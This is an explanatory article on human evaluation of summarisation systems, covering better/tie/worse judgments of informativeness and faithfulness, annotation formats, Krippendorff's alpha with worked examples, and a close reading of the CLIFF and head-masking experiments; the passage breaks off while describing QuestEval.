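# Human Evaluation of Informativeness and Faithfulness in Summarisation: Better, Tie or Worse Judgments and Annotator Training

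## What annotators are asked, and how agreement is measured

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to produce a short version of a longer document. Developers who change a summarisation system usually ask people whether its output has improved. In one common design, annotators read a source document, a summary from an existing system (the baseline) and a summary from the changed system. They judge whether the new summary is better than the baseline summary, tied with it or worse. They do this once for informativeness, which is how well a summary captures the important content of its source, and once for faithfulness, which is whether the source supports everything in the summary.

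An invented example makes the two questions concrete. Suppose a local newspaper prints this:

Harlow Bridge will close to cars on 3 June for repairs. Inspectors found cracks in two of its supports in April. The county council expects the work to last eight weeks and to cost £400,000. Buses will take a detour through Milford.

Four systems summarise it. The last two columns compare each rival with the baseline.

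| System | Summary | Informativeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Harlow Bridge will close to cars for six weeks of repairs after inspectors found cracks. | | |
| Rival A | Harlow Bridge will close to cars on 3 June for six weeks of repairs costing £400,000. A lorry cracked two supports. Buses will go through Milford. | Better | Worse |
| Rival B | Harlow Bridge will close to cars for repairs. | Worse | Better |
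| Rival C | Inspectors found cracks in Harlow Bridge, which will shut to cars for six weeks of repairs. | Tie | Tie |

The baseline gives the length of the work as six weeks instead of eight. Rival A repeats that mistake and mentions a lorry that is not in the source, but it also gives the date, the cost and the detour. Rival B makes no mistakes because it states very little. Rival C rewords the baseline and keeps its error, so the two tie on faithfulness although both are wrong. A tie can mean that two summaries are equally good or equally bad, and the label does not show which. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) made this explicit in its tie option, which let participants call two summaries "equally factual/non-factual".

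### Why there are two questions

If annotators had to say only which summary was better overall, their answers on Rivals A and B would depend on how much each of them minded an invented lorry. Real systems also trade informativeness for faithfulness. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) describes a summariser built to stick to facts extracted from the source. In a hand check of 100 outputs, faithful summaries rose from 68 to 87 and false ones fell from 27 to 6, but informativeness suffered somewhat, according to the paper. Other systems improve informativeness instead. In *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao and Wang (2021) steered a summariser towards the important words of its source and had three fluent English speakers compare 50 pairs of summaries. The steered version won 36.0% of the informativeness judgments and lost 19.3%, while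 82.7% of the faithfulness judgments were ties.

Researchers began asking annotators about faithfulness later than about informativeness. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) surveyed 95 human evaluations from papers published from 2017 to 2019 and found that annotators judged content in 65 of them and faithfulness in only 8.

Faithfulness also needs a more careful definition. The annotator instructions in *PROM* (2023) list two typical failures: the summary contradicts the document (it places a fire in Seattle when the document places it in Portland), or it adds something the document never mentions (the hour the fire broke out). Annotators must also set aside general knowledge. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly looser definition, under which a statement is faithful if the source states it, heavily implies it or logically entails it.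 A statement that is true but absent from the source, such as the year Harlow Bridge opened, is strictly unfaithful. Many papers use the term "factual consistency" instead of faithfulness, and some of them accept such a statement if an outside source confirms it. In *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), which rates four systems against one baseline, annotators put these statements in a separate "world knowledge" category when Wikipedia confirmed them.

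The two dimensions also overlap, because annotators must decide whether an invented detail counts towards informativeness. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) reuses the *PROM* definitions and tells annotators who find a summary inconsistent to count only its consistent information. Without such a rule, a system could score higher on informativeness by making things up. The paper's worked example concerns a girl who died after becoming trapped in a lift. One summary correctly says that she died at home. The other says that she died of cancer, and adds that an appeal hoped to raise £2,000. In the model answer, the first summary wins on faithfulness and the second on informativeness, because the appeal is a main point of the article and still counts when the cancer claim is excluded. By the same rule, Rival A keeps its win on the bridge story.

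### Four ways of asking

On a Likert scale, annotators give each summary a number, usually from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without comparing it with any other. This was the most common format in Steen and Markert's survey, used in 43 of the 95 studies. It requires one rating per summary on each dimension, and two summaries tie if they get the same number. However, two annotators who think a summary is equally good may give it different numbers.

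A pairwise choice removes that problem, because the same annotator judges both summaries at the same time. The number of choices depends on which pairs the researcher wants to compare. Comparing every system with every other takes N(N − 1)/2 choices per article for N systems, so 6 for the four bridge summaries and 45 for ten systems. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, left pairwise comparison out of their experiment because of this growth. Comparing each rival only with the baseline takes just N − 1 choices, but the researcher then has to infer the order of any two rivals from how each did against the baseline.

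If the form offers no tie option, an annotator who sees no difference between the baseline and Rival C must pick at random, and that choice is recorded as a preference. Steen and Markert suspected this had happened in their own study, where annotators ranked summaries for repetitiveness without ties although most of the summaries contained very little repetition. A tie option shows how often annotators see a difference between the systems, but it leaves fewer decisive judgments (better or worse) to analyse. In Iyer and Caragea's comparison on 50 articles, their system won 18% of the faithfulness judgments, tied 74% and lost 8%. That is nine wins and four losses, and a fair coin tossed thirteen times gives a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. This comparison alone is too weak to support the paper's claim of a significant gain in faithfulness. The same annotators recorded no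 ties on informativeness and only ties on readability, so they evidently used the tie option differently for different questions.

Researchers can also reduce ties by removing similar pairs before annotation. *Learning with Rejection* dropped every pair whose summaries shared more than 70% of their words. This makes annotation more efficient, but the resulting percentages no longer represent the systems' ordinary output.

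Best-worst scaling shows the annotator a set of summaries and asks only for the best and the worst. With four summaries, these two choices settle five of the six pairwise comparisons. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that if A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times it was chosen as best minus the percentage of times it was chosen as worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found the method more reliable than a rating scale for the same number of annotations, but their annotators judged how positive or negative words and phrases are, which does not require reading an article first. Annotators also cannot mark a tie for best or worst. Tang and colleagues told annotators who found all the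 summaries equally consistent to choose one anyway.

In the fourth format, annotators answer yes or no to whether the source supports each claim in the summary, and the faithfulness score is the share of claims that are supported. The baseline on Harlow Bridge makes three claims (it will close to cars for repairs, the repairs will last six weeks, inspectors found cracks), of which two are supported, so it scores 0.67. Rival A has three supported claims out of five, for 0.60, and Rival B has one out of one, for 1. Because the score is a share, additional supported claims raise it even if the summary's errors stay the same. If Rival A had left out the lorry, it would have scored three out of four, or 0.75, which is higher than the baseline, even though both summaries would contain the same error. An annotator comparing the two summaries as wholes might well have called that a tie.

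The Pyramid method is a counterpart to claim checking for informativeness. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) describes how someone first splits a human-written reference summary into units of content, and annotators then mark which of those units the system's summary contains.

For one annotator, one dimension and the four bridge summaries, the bill comes to this:

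| Format | Judgments | Two equal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Likert rating | 4 ratings | Get the same number |
| Pairwise, baseline only | 3 choices | Tie, if the form allows it |
| Pairwise, every pair | 6 choices | Tie, if the form allows it |
| Best-worst scaling | 2 picks | Forced apart if they are the best or worst |
| Claim by claim | 12 yes/no answers | Get the same share |

The count slightly overstates how much work the short formats save, since the annotator has to read the article in every format. When Krishna and colleagues timed people checking claims against science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, the median was 41 seconds per claim overall but 116 seconds per claim for the first five, when the annotators were still getting to know the story. Claim checking took more work but produced closer agreement. On a 100-point scale, different annotators' scores for the same long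 summary had an average standard deviation of 7.8 when they checked claims and 14.0 when they rated the summary as a whole. Checking only a random half of the claims mostly preserved the order of the summaries (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full check) but increased the spread by 30 to 40%. The gain should be smaller on one-sentence news summaries, which contain only two or three claims.

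A study can use different formats for different qualities. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) used a three-star rating for faithfulness, from major error to no error, and best-worst scaling for informativeness. That division seems sensible, since "no factual error" is meaningful for a single summary, while "informative" mostly makes sense in comparison with other summaries.

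### Krippendorff's alpha

If two annotators give the same label to 80% of the comparisons, that sounds like good agreement. It may be nothing of the kind, because people who label at random also agree some of the time, and they agree very often when one label dominates. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

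α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that annotators disagree more than chance would have them do.

Take ten comparisons with the baseline, labelled by two annotators.

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
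| Annotator 1 | better | better | better | better | tie | tie | tie | worse | worse | worse |
| Annotator 2 | better | better | better | tie | tie | tie | tie | worse | worse | better |

The two annotators disagree on comparisons 4 and 10, so Dₒ is 2/10, or 0.20. Their twenty labels together include 8 better, 7 tie and 5 worse. The chance that two labels drawn at random from these, without replacement, match is (8×7 + 7×6 + 5×4) / (20×19) = 118/380, or 0.31, so the expected disagreement, Dₑ, is 0.69. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.69 = 0.71.

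Now suppose that both annotators call the first eight comparisons ties. On the ninth, one says better and the other tie; on the tenth, one says tie and the other worse. They still agree on 80%. But the 20 labels are now 18 ties, one better and one worse, so two labels drawn at random match 306 times in 380, and Dₑ falls to 0.19. Alpha is −0.03. The annotators agree that most pairs are ties, but they have not shown that they can agree on which pairs are not. *RedactionBench* (2026) gives the same reason for using alpha when labellers mark the words to black out in a document. Most words are harmless, so a labeller who almost always answers "safe" would agree with the others on most words.

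Both calculations treat the labels as categories with no order. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how inconsistently language models grade text, describes this "nominal" version, in which any two different labels count as complete disagreement. But better, tie and worse do have an order, and a disagreement between better and worse is surely more serious than one between better and tie. Krippendorff's alpha can account for this with other measures of the distance between labels. If a difference of one step counts as 1 and a difference of two steps counts as 4 (the square of the distance), the ten comparisons in the table give an alpha of 0.62 instead of 0.71, because the disagreement on the tenth is between better and worse. An alpha reported without its distance measure is therefore hard to compare with another.

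Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Judgments of summaries seldom reach these levels. In the head-masking study, Cao and Wang report 0.30 for informativeness and 0.47 for faithfulness. If they used the nominal version of alpha, their percentages imply that two annotators gave the same label about 55% of the time on informativeness and 84% of the time on faithfulness. Most of that gap arises because so many faithfulness judgments were ties, which makes agreement by chance more likely, and alpha corrects for much of it.

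### Whether the ranking of systems would hold

Alpha measures agreement on individual summaries, but a developer usually wants to know whether the new system beats the old one overall. That conclusion can be reliable even when annotators disagree about individual articles. Suppose annotators prefer system X to system Y 60% of the time, independently of one another and of the article. Two annotators will agree on 52% of articles (0.6² + 0.4²), which is the agreement those proportions would produce by chance, so alpha is 0. Yet over 300 such judgments X will win about 180, and the probability that it wins fewer than half is well under one in a thousand.

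Split-half reliability measures this second kind of stability. Steen and Markert compute it by randomly dividing the judgments into two groups that share neither annotators nor documents, as if two teams had run the study separately. They average each system's scores within each half, correlate the two sets of averages, and take the mean correlation over 1,000 random splits. Their experiment covered five sets of summaries of 100 news articles, with 60 crowd workers for each task. For coherence ratings, alpha was 0.22 and split-half reliability was 0.96. The workers agreed little on how coherent a given summary was, but two independent teams would still have scored the systems almost identically.

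Alpha still matters, because a correlation over five systems rests on only five points. One very bad system can push it close to 1 even when the other four rank differently in the two halves. Neither measure detects a mistake that every annotator makes. If they all fail to notice that the bridge repairs will take eight weeks, not six, they agree perfectly on a wrong score.

### Programs in place of annotators

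Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so most papers also report automatic metrics, which score summaries without a human reader. ROUGE, the oldest metric in wide use, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Mentioning Milford can raise Rival A's ROUGE score, but ROUGE doesn't check the lorry against the article. Faithfulness metrics compare the summary with the source itself, for instance by classifying each sentence as supported or not, or by answering the same questions from both texts and comparing the answers.

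An LLM judge is a large language model that is given much the same instructions as a human annotator and answers in the same format, whether a rating, a choice or a yes or no. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the ChatGPT of the time, which newer models have since surpassed. Rating 1,600 news summaries cost about $3.20, against an estimated $60 for one human annotator. When choosing between two summaries, the model matched the human choice 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 61.5% for the best of the older metrics. Its results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Its ranking of systems on factual consistency correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.83 with a bare prompt, but at −0.15 when the researchers added the definitions and step-by-step instructions the experts had used.

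## Four systems rated against one baseline: two experiments from 2021

The simplest comparison has one changed system and one question. Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020) used it in *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* to test a corrector, a program that reads an article and a finished summary and replaces wrong details in the summary. One summary in their paper named Valerie Braham among the 17 people who died in terror attacks in Paris. The corrector changed the name to Philippe Braham, her husband and the actual victim.

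Zhu and colleagues picked 100 CNN/DailyMail articles for which the corrector had changed the summary from a system called BottomUp. They shuffled the two versions and asked three labellers which was more factually correct. The corrected version won 42.3% of the judgments, lost 15.0% and tied 42.7%. For UniLM, a summariser that makes fewer factual errors, the corrected version won 31.2%, lost 20.4% and tied 48.4%. These figures cover only summaries that the corrector changed. It left 51.7% of BottomUp's CNN/DailyMail summaries unchanged, and these would all count as ties. Across all of BottomUp's CNN/DailyMail summaries, the corrected version would win about 20% of comparisons, lose about 7% and tie the rest.

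Cao and Wang's head-masking study put both questions to its judges. The summariser, BART, writes one word at a time, and at each step a set of components called attention heads weighs the words of the article. Cao and Wang trained a separate program to tag the article's important words, and then hid all the other words from some of the heads. BART itself stayed as it was. Since the change acts on which content the model picks up, one would expect it to affect informativeness more than faithfulness, and it did. Fifty pairs and three judges make 150 judgments on each question:

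| | Better | Tie | Worse | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 36.0% (54) | 44.7% (67) | 19.3% (29) | +16.7 |
| Faithfulness | 10.0% (15) | 82.7% (124) | 7.3% (11) | +2.7 |

A lead of 15 to 11 is very small, and Cao and Wang claim no substantial improvement in faithfulness. The paper includes no instructions for the judges, and it is unclear whether the judges knew which summary came from the masked model. Cao and Wang documented their second experiment of 2021 much more fully.

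### The CLIFF experiment

In CLIFF, which Cao and Wang published in November 2021, the aim was to train summarisers that make fewer factual errors. All five systems in the human evaluation start from BART. The baseline learned by cross-entropy training, the standard method, which rewards a model for predicting each next word of a human-written reference summary. A model trained this way sees only good summaries and never learns what a bad one looks like. The four rivals each try to make up for that:

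- Entailment reranking keeps the baseline model and changes the last step. The model drafts several candidate summaries, and a separate program called FactCC picks the one that it scores as best supported by the article.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every word in a deliberately faulty summary. To make one, Cao and Wang blanked out a name in a reference summary and let BART fill the gap without seeing the article. In their example, an owl found in Flintshire becomes an owl found in South Yorkshire.
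- Batch contrastive learning trains the model to represent correct summaries of an article in similar ways internally, and to keep wrong ones apart from them. The wrong ones here are simply summaries of other articles.
- Low-confidence contrastive learning works in the same way but with more realistic mistakes. Its wrong examples are summaries that a trained system wrote itself, in which it gave a low probability to the start of a name or number. One of these has a golden owl turning up in a former coal mine in Lancashire.

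Cao and Wang randomly selected 100 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. For each article, three judges read the text, then the baseline summary, then the four other systems' summaries, which appeared in random order without the systems' names. Each judge compared each of the four summaries with the baseline, once for informativeness and once for factual consistency. Each judge therefore made 1,600 judgments, for a total of 4,800.

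This design saves reading time, because an annotator makes eight judgments after reading an article once. But a single poor baseline summary can lead annotators to rate all four systems as better, so the four results are not independent.

Two of the three judges had worked on an earlier part of the project, a study of the errors in 600 summaries by BART and another model, PEGASUS. They marked the exact words that were wrong and labelled each error as intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic error misrepresents something in the article, such as a claim that a school was named after the Islamic State group when, according to the article, it was named after a stretch of the Thames. An extrinsic error adds something that neither the article nor Wikipedia supports. The two compared their labels after every 50 samples and settled any disagreement. Even so, their agreement was modest. Fleiss' kappa,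 which corrects for chance much as alpha does, was 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail. Cao and Wang say only that the third judge was experienced.

This exercise gave the judges practice in finding errors, which prepared them to rate faithfulness. Cao and Wang describe no comparable exercise for informativeness, where a judge has to decide which facts in an article matter.

### What counted as better, tied and worse

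The guideline explains both questions with a single news story, the one about a girl's death in a lift that Iyer and Caragea later used as well. The baseline summary describes an appeal to raise £10,000 for the family of a three-year-old girl, which has brought in more than £20,000. The article gives the original target as £2,000. Six invented rivals then illustrate the six possible verdicts:

| Question | Verdict | How the rival differs from the baseline | Reason given |
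|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Better | Gives the original target of £2,000 | The target is important content |
| Informativeness | Tie | Drops the £10,000 and the girl's age | Losing incorrect content costs nothing |
| Informativeness | Worse | Leaves out the girl's death | The death is important content |
| Factual consistency | Better | Drops the sums of money and makes the girl eight | The wrong sums are gone |
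| Factual consistency | Tie | Changes £10,000 to £5,000 and the age to seven | The errors are similar |
| Factual consistency | Worse | Has the family themselves set a £10,000 target | An invented event is worse than a wrong detail |

The last row shows that judges were to weigh errors by how serious they are, with an invented event counting as worse than a wrong number. The summary that wins on factual consistency still gives an age, eight, that does not appear in the article text printed in the guideline. A system could therefore beat the baseline with a summary that contained errors, as long as the baseline's errors were worse, so a high win rate in this experiment does not imply a high share of error-free summaries.

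In the table, a system that deletes a wrong detail wins on factual consistency and ties on informativeness, but if it also deletes a correct detail, it may lose on informativeness. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline reported that the supermarket chain Tesco was selling its American stores in a deal worth about 150 million. In the article, £150m is what getting rid of the business will cost Tesco. The contrastive model's summary leaves out the figure and is otherwise almost identical, so under the guideline it wins on factual consistency and ties on informativeness.

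### Factual gains, and a loss on informativeness

In the full results below, each group of three numbers gives the percentage of judgments in which the rival was better than, tied with and worse than the baseline. The net win rate follows each group.

| Dataset | Rival | Informativeness | Net | Factual consistency | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Entailment reranking | 3.3 / 84.3 / 12.3 | −9.0 | 23.7 / 71.7 / 4.7 | +19.0 |
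| XSum | Unlikelihood training | 6.3 / 80.7 / 13.0 | −6.7 | 26.3 / 62.0 / 11.7 | +14.6 |
| XSum | Contrastive, batch | 5.3 / 80.0 / 14.7 | −9.4 | 21.7 / 68.0 / 10.3 | +11.4 |
| XSum | Contrastive, low-confidence | 8.7 / 78.3 / 13.0 | −4.3 | 31.3 / 61.7 / 7.0 | +24.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Entailment reranking | 2.3 / 86.3 / 11.3 | −9.0 | 4.7 / 94.7 / 0.7 | +4.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Unlikelihood training | 18.0 / 71.0 / 11.0 | +7.0 | 17.3 / 79.7 / 3.0 | +14.3 |
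| CNN/DailyMail | Contrastive, batch | 17.3 / 74.7 / 8.0 | +9.3 | 20.7 / 77.0 / 2.3 | +18.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Contrastive, low-confidence | 15.7 / 75.7 / 8.7 | +7.0 | 20.0 / 77.7 / 2.3 | +17.7 |

Every system beat the baseline for factual consistency on both datasets. The low-confidence variant did best on XSum, with a net win rate of 24.3 points. On CNN/DailyMail, the low-confidence and batch variants were less than one point apart, too small a difference to favour either.

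The judges rated entailment reranking more favourably on XSum than Cao and Wang do in their discussion. The percentages fit 300 judgments per system, of which reranking won 71 and lost 14. It had the fewest losses of the four systems and the second-best net result. Cao and Wang point out that it ties with the baseline more often than the other systems do, and they write elsewhere in the paper that it can select summaries with peculiar wording and no better facts. It has many ties because it often makes no difference, but when it did affect the facts, it usually improved them.

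On XSum, all four rivals lost to the baseline on informativeness more often than they won. The low-confidence variant had 26 wins and 39 losses, yet the paper describes its XSum summaries as "more frequently rated as being more informative and more factual" than the baseline's. That is correct for factuality but not for informativeness. The sentence would be defensible as a comparison among the four rivals, since the variant had the highest share of informativeness wins at 8.7%, but the paper makes the comparison with the baseline. The 26 to 39 split could be due to chance, but it doesn't support a claim of improvement, and the other three rivals did worse.

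The CNN/DailyMail results support the paper's summary of its findings. The three systems that learned from faulty or mismatched summaries were rated better than the baseline more often than worse on both informativeness and faithfulness. Only reranking was rated worse more often than better on informativeness.

Summary length is a likely reason the same methods reduced information on XSum and added it on CNN/DailyMail. An XSum summary is one sentence, and in the earlier error study 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries contained at least one extrinsic error. A model that has learned to avoid doubtful names and numbers therefore has to leave many of them out, and one sentence has little room for other details. CNN/DailyMail summaries run to about three sentences and stay close to the article's wording, so a model can drop one detail and include another.

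Cao and Wang had the judges record whether each rival system had corrected a baseline error by deleting it, by substituting the right information, or both. The two contrastive models substituted more often than reranking or unlikelihood training did. Substitution should protect informativeness, and the low-confidence variant did have the smallest loss of informativeness on XSum. But the batch variant had the largest, so the way a system corrects errors cannot fully explain these losses.

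### Highlighted errors in the baseline

The judges saw the baseline summary with its errors highlighted, while the rival systems' summaries had no highlights. Without the highlights, it would have been hard to record whether a rival had deleted or replaced an error. But the judges could also see them when giving their verdicts.

On the Harlow Bridge story, the words "six weeks" in the baseline would be highlighted. A judge would see at once that Rival B avoids this mistake, and would mark it better. The invented lorry in Rival A would not be highlighted. If the judge overlooked it, Rival A would seem to have only the baseline's error, and the judge would mark a tie instead of "worse". A rival that replaced the baseline's error with a new one could also be wrongly marked better if the judge missed the new error. Judges could overlook errors in the rivals but not in the baseline, so their mistakes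 should mostly favour the rivals.

Studies of other tasks suggest that the effect is real, though none reproduces this exact situation. People who read without help miss errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labellers at OpenAI to find flaws in summaries of short texts. Labellers who could also see a language model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws. If that rate held here, unaided readers would find about two-thirds as many flaws as aided ones.

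Marks also seem to lower people's opinion of a text. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had professional translators score English-to-German translations with and without possible errors marked in advance by GPT-4. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7 out of 100 with the marks, and the authors suspect that the marks drew attention to the negative side of each translation. Part of the fall may be legitimate, since the translators ended up with more than three times as many errors per passage, and some of those must have been real errors that unaided readers had missed. Either way, a text with marks is at a disadvantage when compared with a text without them.

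One of their results suggests the opposite. To test attention, Zouhar and colleagues planted nonsense in some translations and left it unmarked. Translators who had marks elsewhere in the text caught it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those who worked without marks. Evidently, marks don't necessarily make people miss other errors, and a judge who has just seen a highlighted error in the baseline may look for the same kind of mistake in the other summaries. The planted nonsense was obvious, though (one sentence about a postponed meeting mentioned squirrels), and a wrong but plausible date is easier to miss.

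Two other features of the CLIFF design could bias judges in the same direction as the highlights. The judges knew which summary was the baseline. The guideline's instruction to identify the operations each system had made "to achieve better factual consistency" also implied that the system had tried to improve it. Zhu and colleagues avoided both problems by shuffling the original and corrected summaries and asking a neutral question.

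This probably made the factual gain look larger than it was, but the direction of the result is probably right. On XSum the low-confidence variant won 94 judgments and lost 21. To erase that lead of 73, almost a quarter of its 300 verdicts would have to be one step too generous, which seems a lot for three experienced judges reading single sentences. The judges also labelled the individual errors in each system's summaries, and the contrastive models had fewer errors of both types than the baseline. This isn't an independent check, because the same people did it, but it doesn't rest on comparing a marked text with an unmarked one. Batch contrastive learning led by only 34 judgments on XSum, so fewer overly generous verdicts would erase its lead.

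The highlights make the informativeness result on XSum more convincing. Judges were supposed to disregard incorrect content when they judged informativeness. They could do so reliably for the baseline, whose errors were highlighted, but an unnoticed error in a rival's summary would have counted as useful information. The highlights should therefore have helped the rivals on informativeness too, yet all four still lost to the baseline.

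### Facts from Wikipedia

The second question in CLIFF is also looser than faithfulness because it makes an exception for facts that Wikipedia confirms. One article in the instructions for the error study reports that an aid worker was abducted in Quetta. A summary places the killing in Pakistan, which the article does not mention. Wikipedia confirms that Quetta is in Pakistan, so the detail counted as world knowledge, not as an error. The summary also blames Islamist militants for the killing, which counted as an error because neither the article nor Wikipedia supported it.

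Some verdicts would change under a strict definition of faithfulness. Suppose the baseline adds a footballer's first name that is correct but absent from the article, and a rival leaves it out. The CLIFF judges should call that a tie, while a judge of strict faithfulness should prefer the rival. Cao and Wang counted how many summaries contained world knowledge. On XSum, all four rivals had fewer such summaries than the baseline, so a strict rule would probably have increased their lead. On CNN/DailyMail, they had as many or more, so they might have won less often under a strict rule. The factual-consistency percentages from CLIFF and the faithfulness percentages from the head-masking study therefore measure different things, and comparing them directly would be a mistake.

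### Why the alphas differ so much

On XSum, alpha was 0.33 for informativeness and 0.62 for factual consistency. On CNN/DailyMail, it was 0.34 and 0.89. On XSum, the judges did not agree far more often about factual consistency than about informativeness, despite the difference in alpha.

Cao and Wang do not report how often two judges gave the same verdict, but alpha and the label shares together are enough to estimate it, provided that they used the nominal version of alpha, with unordered categories. Add up the four rivals on XSum. Of 1,200 verdicts on informativeness, 71 were better, 970 were ties and 159 were worse. Two verdicts drawn at random from these match with a probability of

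0.059² + 0.808² + 0.133² ≈ 0.67

so the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is about 0.33. Turning the formula for alpha around gives the observed disagreement:

Dₒ = (1 − α) × Dₑ = (1 − 0.33) × 0.33 ≈ 0.22

Two judges therefore agreed on about 78% of the comparisons. For factual consistency, the 1,200 verdicts were 309 better, 790 ties and 101 worse. Dₑ is 0.49 and Dₒ is 0.38 × 0.49 ≈ 0.19, so two judges agreed on about 81% of the comparisons. The agreement rates for the two questions differ by only three percentage points, but alpha is nearly twice as high for factual consistency.

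The difference lies in how much agreement chance alone would produce. Alpha is the share of the possible gain over chance that the judges achieved. On informativeness, 81% of verdicts were ties, so chance would give 67% agreement. The judges gained 11 of the remaining 33 points, or a third. On factual consistency, 66% of verdicts were ties, so chance would give 51% agreement, and the judges gained about 31 of the remaining 49 points.

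The assumption that the categories are unordered makes little difference here. If Cao and Wang used squared distances instead, agreement on XSum is at least 75% for informativeness and 76% for factual consistency, so agreement on the two questions is still similar.

Alpha is arguably too strict here, since the judges agreed on nearly four out of five informativeness comparisons and still got a score that most textbooks would call poor. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, describes a more lenient measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays steadier when one label dominates. With the estimates above, AC1 is 0.74 for informativeness and 0.75 for factual consistency on XSum, so the gap between the two questions nearly disappears.

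Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, defend the low score. They argue that reliability requires annotators to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is very common, the test is whether annotators agree on the rare ones. They show that when one of two labels is rare, a chance-corrected coefficient roughly equals the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave.

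The same idea applies to the CLIFF judges, whose decisive verdicts (better or worse) were rarer than their ties. Their estimated rate of disagreement limits how often a second judge would have repeated a decisive verdict. On XSum, the judges disagreed on 21.8% of informativeness comparisons. If every disagreement was between a decisive verdict and a tie, a given judge gave the decisive verdict in half of them, or 10.9% of comparisons. Decisive verdicts made up 19.2% of all verdicts, so a second judge failed to repeat 10.9 out of every 19.2 and repeated the other 43%. If some disagreements were between better and worse, the true figure is lower.

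| Dataset and question | Ties | Agreement by chance | Estimated agreement | Alpha | Decisive verdicts repeated (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, informativeness | 81% | 67% | 78% | 0.33 | 43% |
| XSum, factual consistency | 66% | 51% | 81% | 0.62 | 73% |
| CNN/DailyMail, informativeness | 77% | 62% | 75% | 0.34 | 46% |
| CNN/DailyMail, factual consistency | 82% | 70% | 97% | 0.89 | 91% |

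Unlike the estimated agreement column, the last column follows alpha closely. When a CLIFF judge saw a difference in informativeness, a second judge was more likely than not to disagree. An agreement rate of 78% or an AC1 of 0.74 hides this disagreement, which matters because net win rates come entirely from decisive verdicts.

The table also shows that frequent ties do not always produce a low alpha. Ties were most common on factual consistency for CNN/DailyMail, where alpha was 0.89. Alpha stays high if the judges agree on which few pairs differ.

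When there are few decisive labels, however, changing just one or two can shift alpha a lot. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) gives a toy example with six items, each labelled by three people. Changing a single label lowers raw agreement from 94.4% to 88.9% and alpha from 0.7 to 0.24. A second change leaves raw agreement unchanged but lowers alpha to −0.06. These figures are consistent with a case in which all three people first give one item the rare label, then two do, then only one. CLIFF has far more data, but this general sensitivity is why James wants researchers to publish confidence intervals with their agreement scores and account for uneven labels, whereas Cao and Wang published only the alphas.

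Part of the gap is genuine. On CNN/DailyMail the judges agreed much more often about facts than about content, 97% against 75%. Facts may be easier to agree on because judges can check them against the article. But the judges also had more help with facts. Two of them had practised finding errors on 600 summaries and talked through their disagreements as they went, and all three worked from the same highlights.

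Highlights alone can raise agreement between annotators. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, the paper that introduced FactCC, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers judge whether 100 summary sentences were consistent with their articles. When a version of FactCC highlighted passages for the workers, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.157 to 0.253 and the average time per task fell from 225 to 178 seconds. In the translation study by Zouhar and colleagues, the correlation between different annotators' scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533. Neither increase proves that the judgments became more accurate, and Kryściński and colleagues warned that their highlights could have biased the workers, even though the instructions described them as only suggestions.

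Cao and Wang do not say who marked the baseline's errors. The marks probably came from the earlier error study, which covered summaries from a BART system of the same kind. If so, two of the three judges had helped make the marks that all three relied on. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's rule that a reliability test needs people who work independently, from written instructions fixed in advance. They add that experts who have long worked together may agree because they know the purpose of the research. The CLIFF judges conferred during the error study, and nothing suggests that they discussed the comparisons themselves. Still, the alpha of 0.89 measures how well these three people agreed after that preparation and with the errors already marked. Three strangers given the same guideline but no highlights would probably agree less.

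The judges had neither the practice nor the marks to help them rate informativeness. Alpha for these ratings was similar across experiments: 0.30 in the head-masking study, 0.33 on XSum and 0.34 on CNN/DailyMail.

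## The same systems ranked by automatic faithfulness metrics

Cao and Wang also scored their BART systems with QuestEval, FactCC and ROUGE, so we can compare the judges' ranking with three automatic ones. Better programs have since replaced QuestEval and FactCC, but the older programs' faults still matter because the newer ones share some of them.

### QuestEval: questions put to both texts

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, check a summary by asking questions about it. One language model writes the questions and another answers them. The first takes each name and noun in a text as an answer and writes a question to fit it. The program discards any question that the second model cannot answer correctly from the text it came from. It then works in two directions:

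- For precision, the questions come from the summary and the second model answers them from the article. The program measures how many words the two answers have in common.
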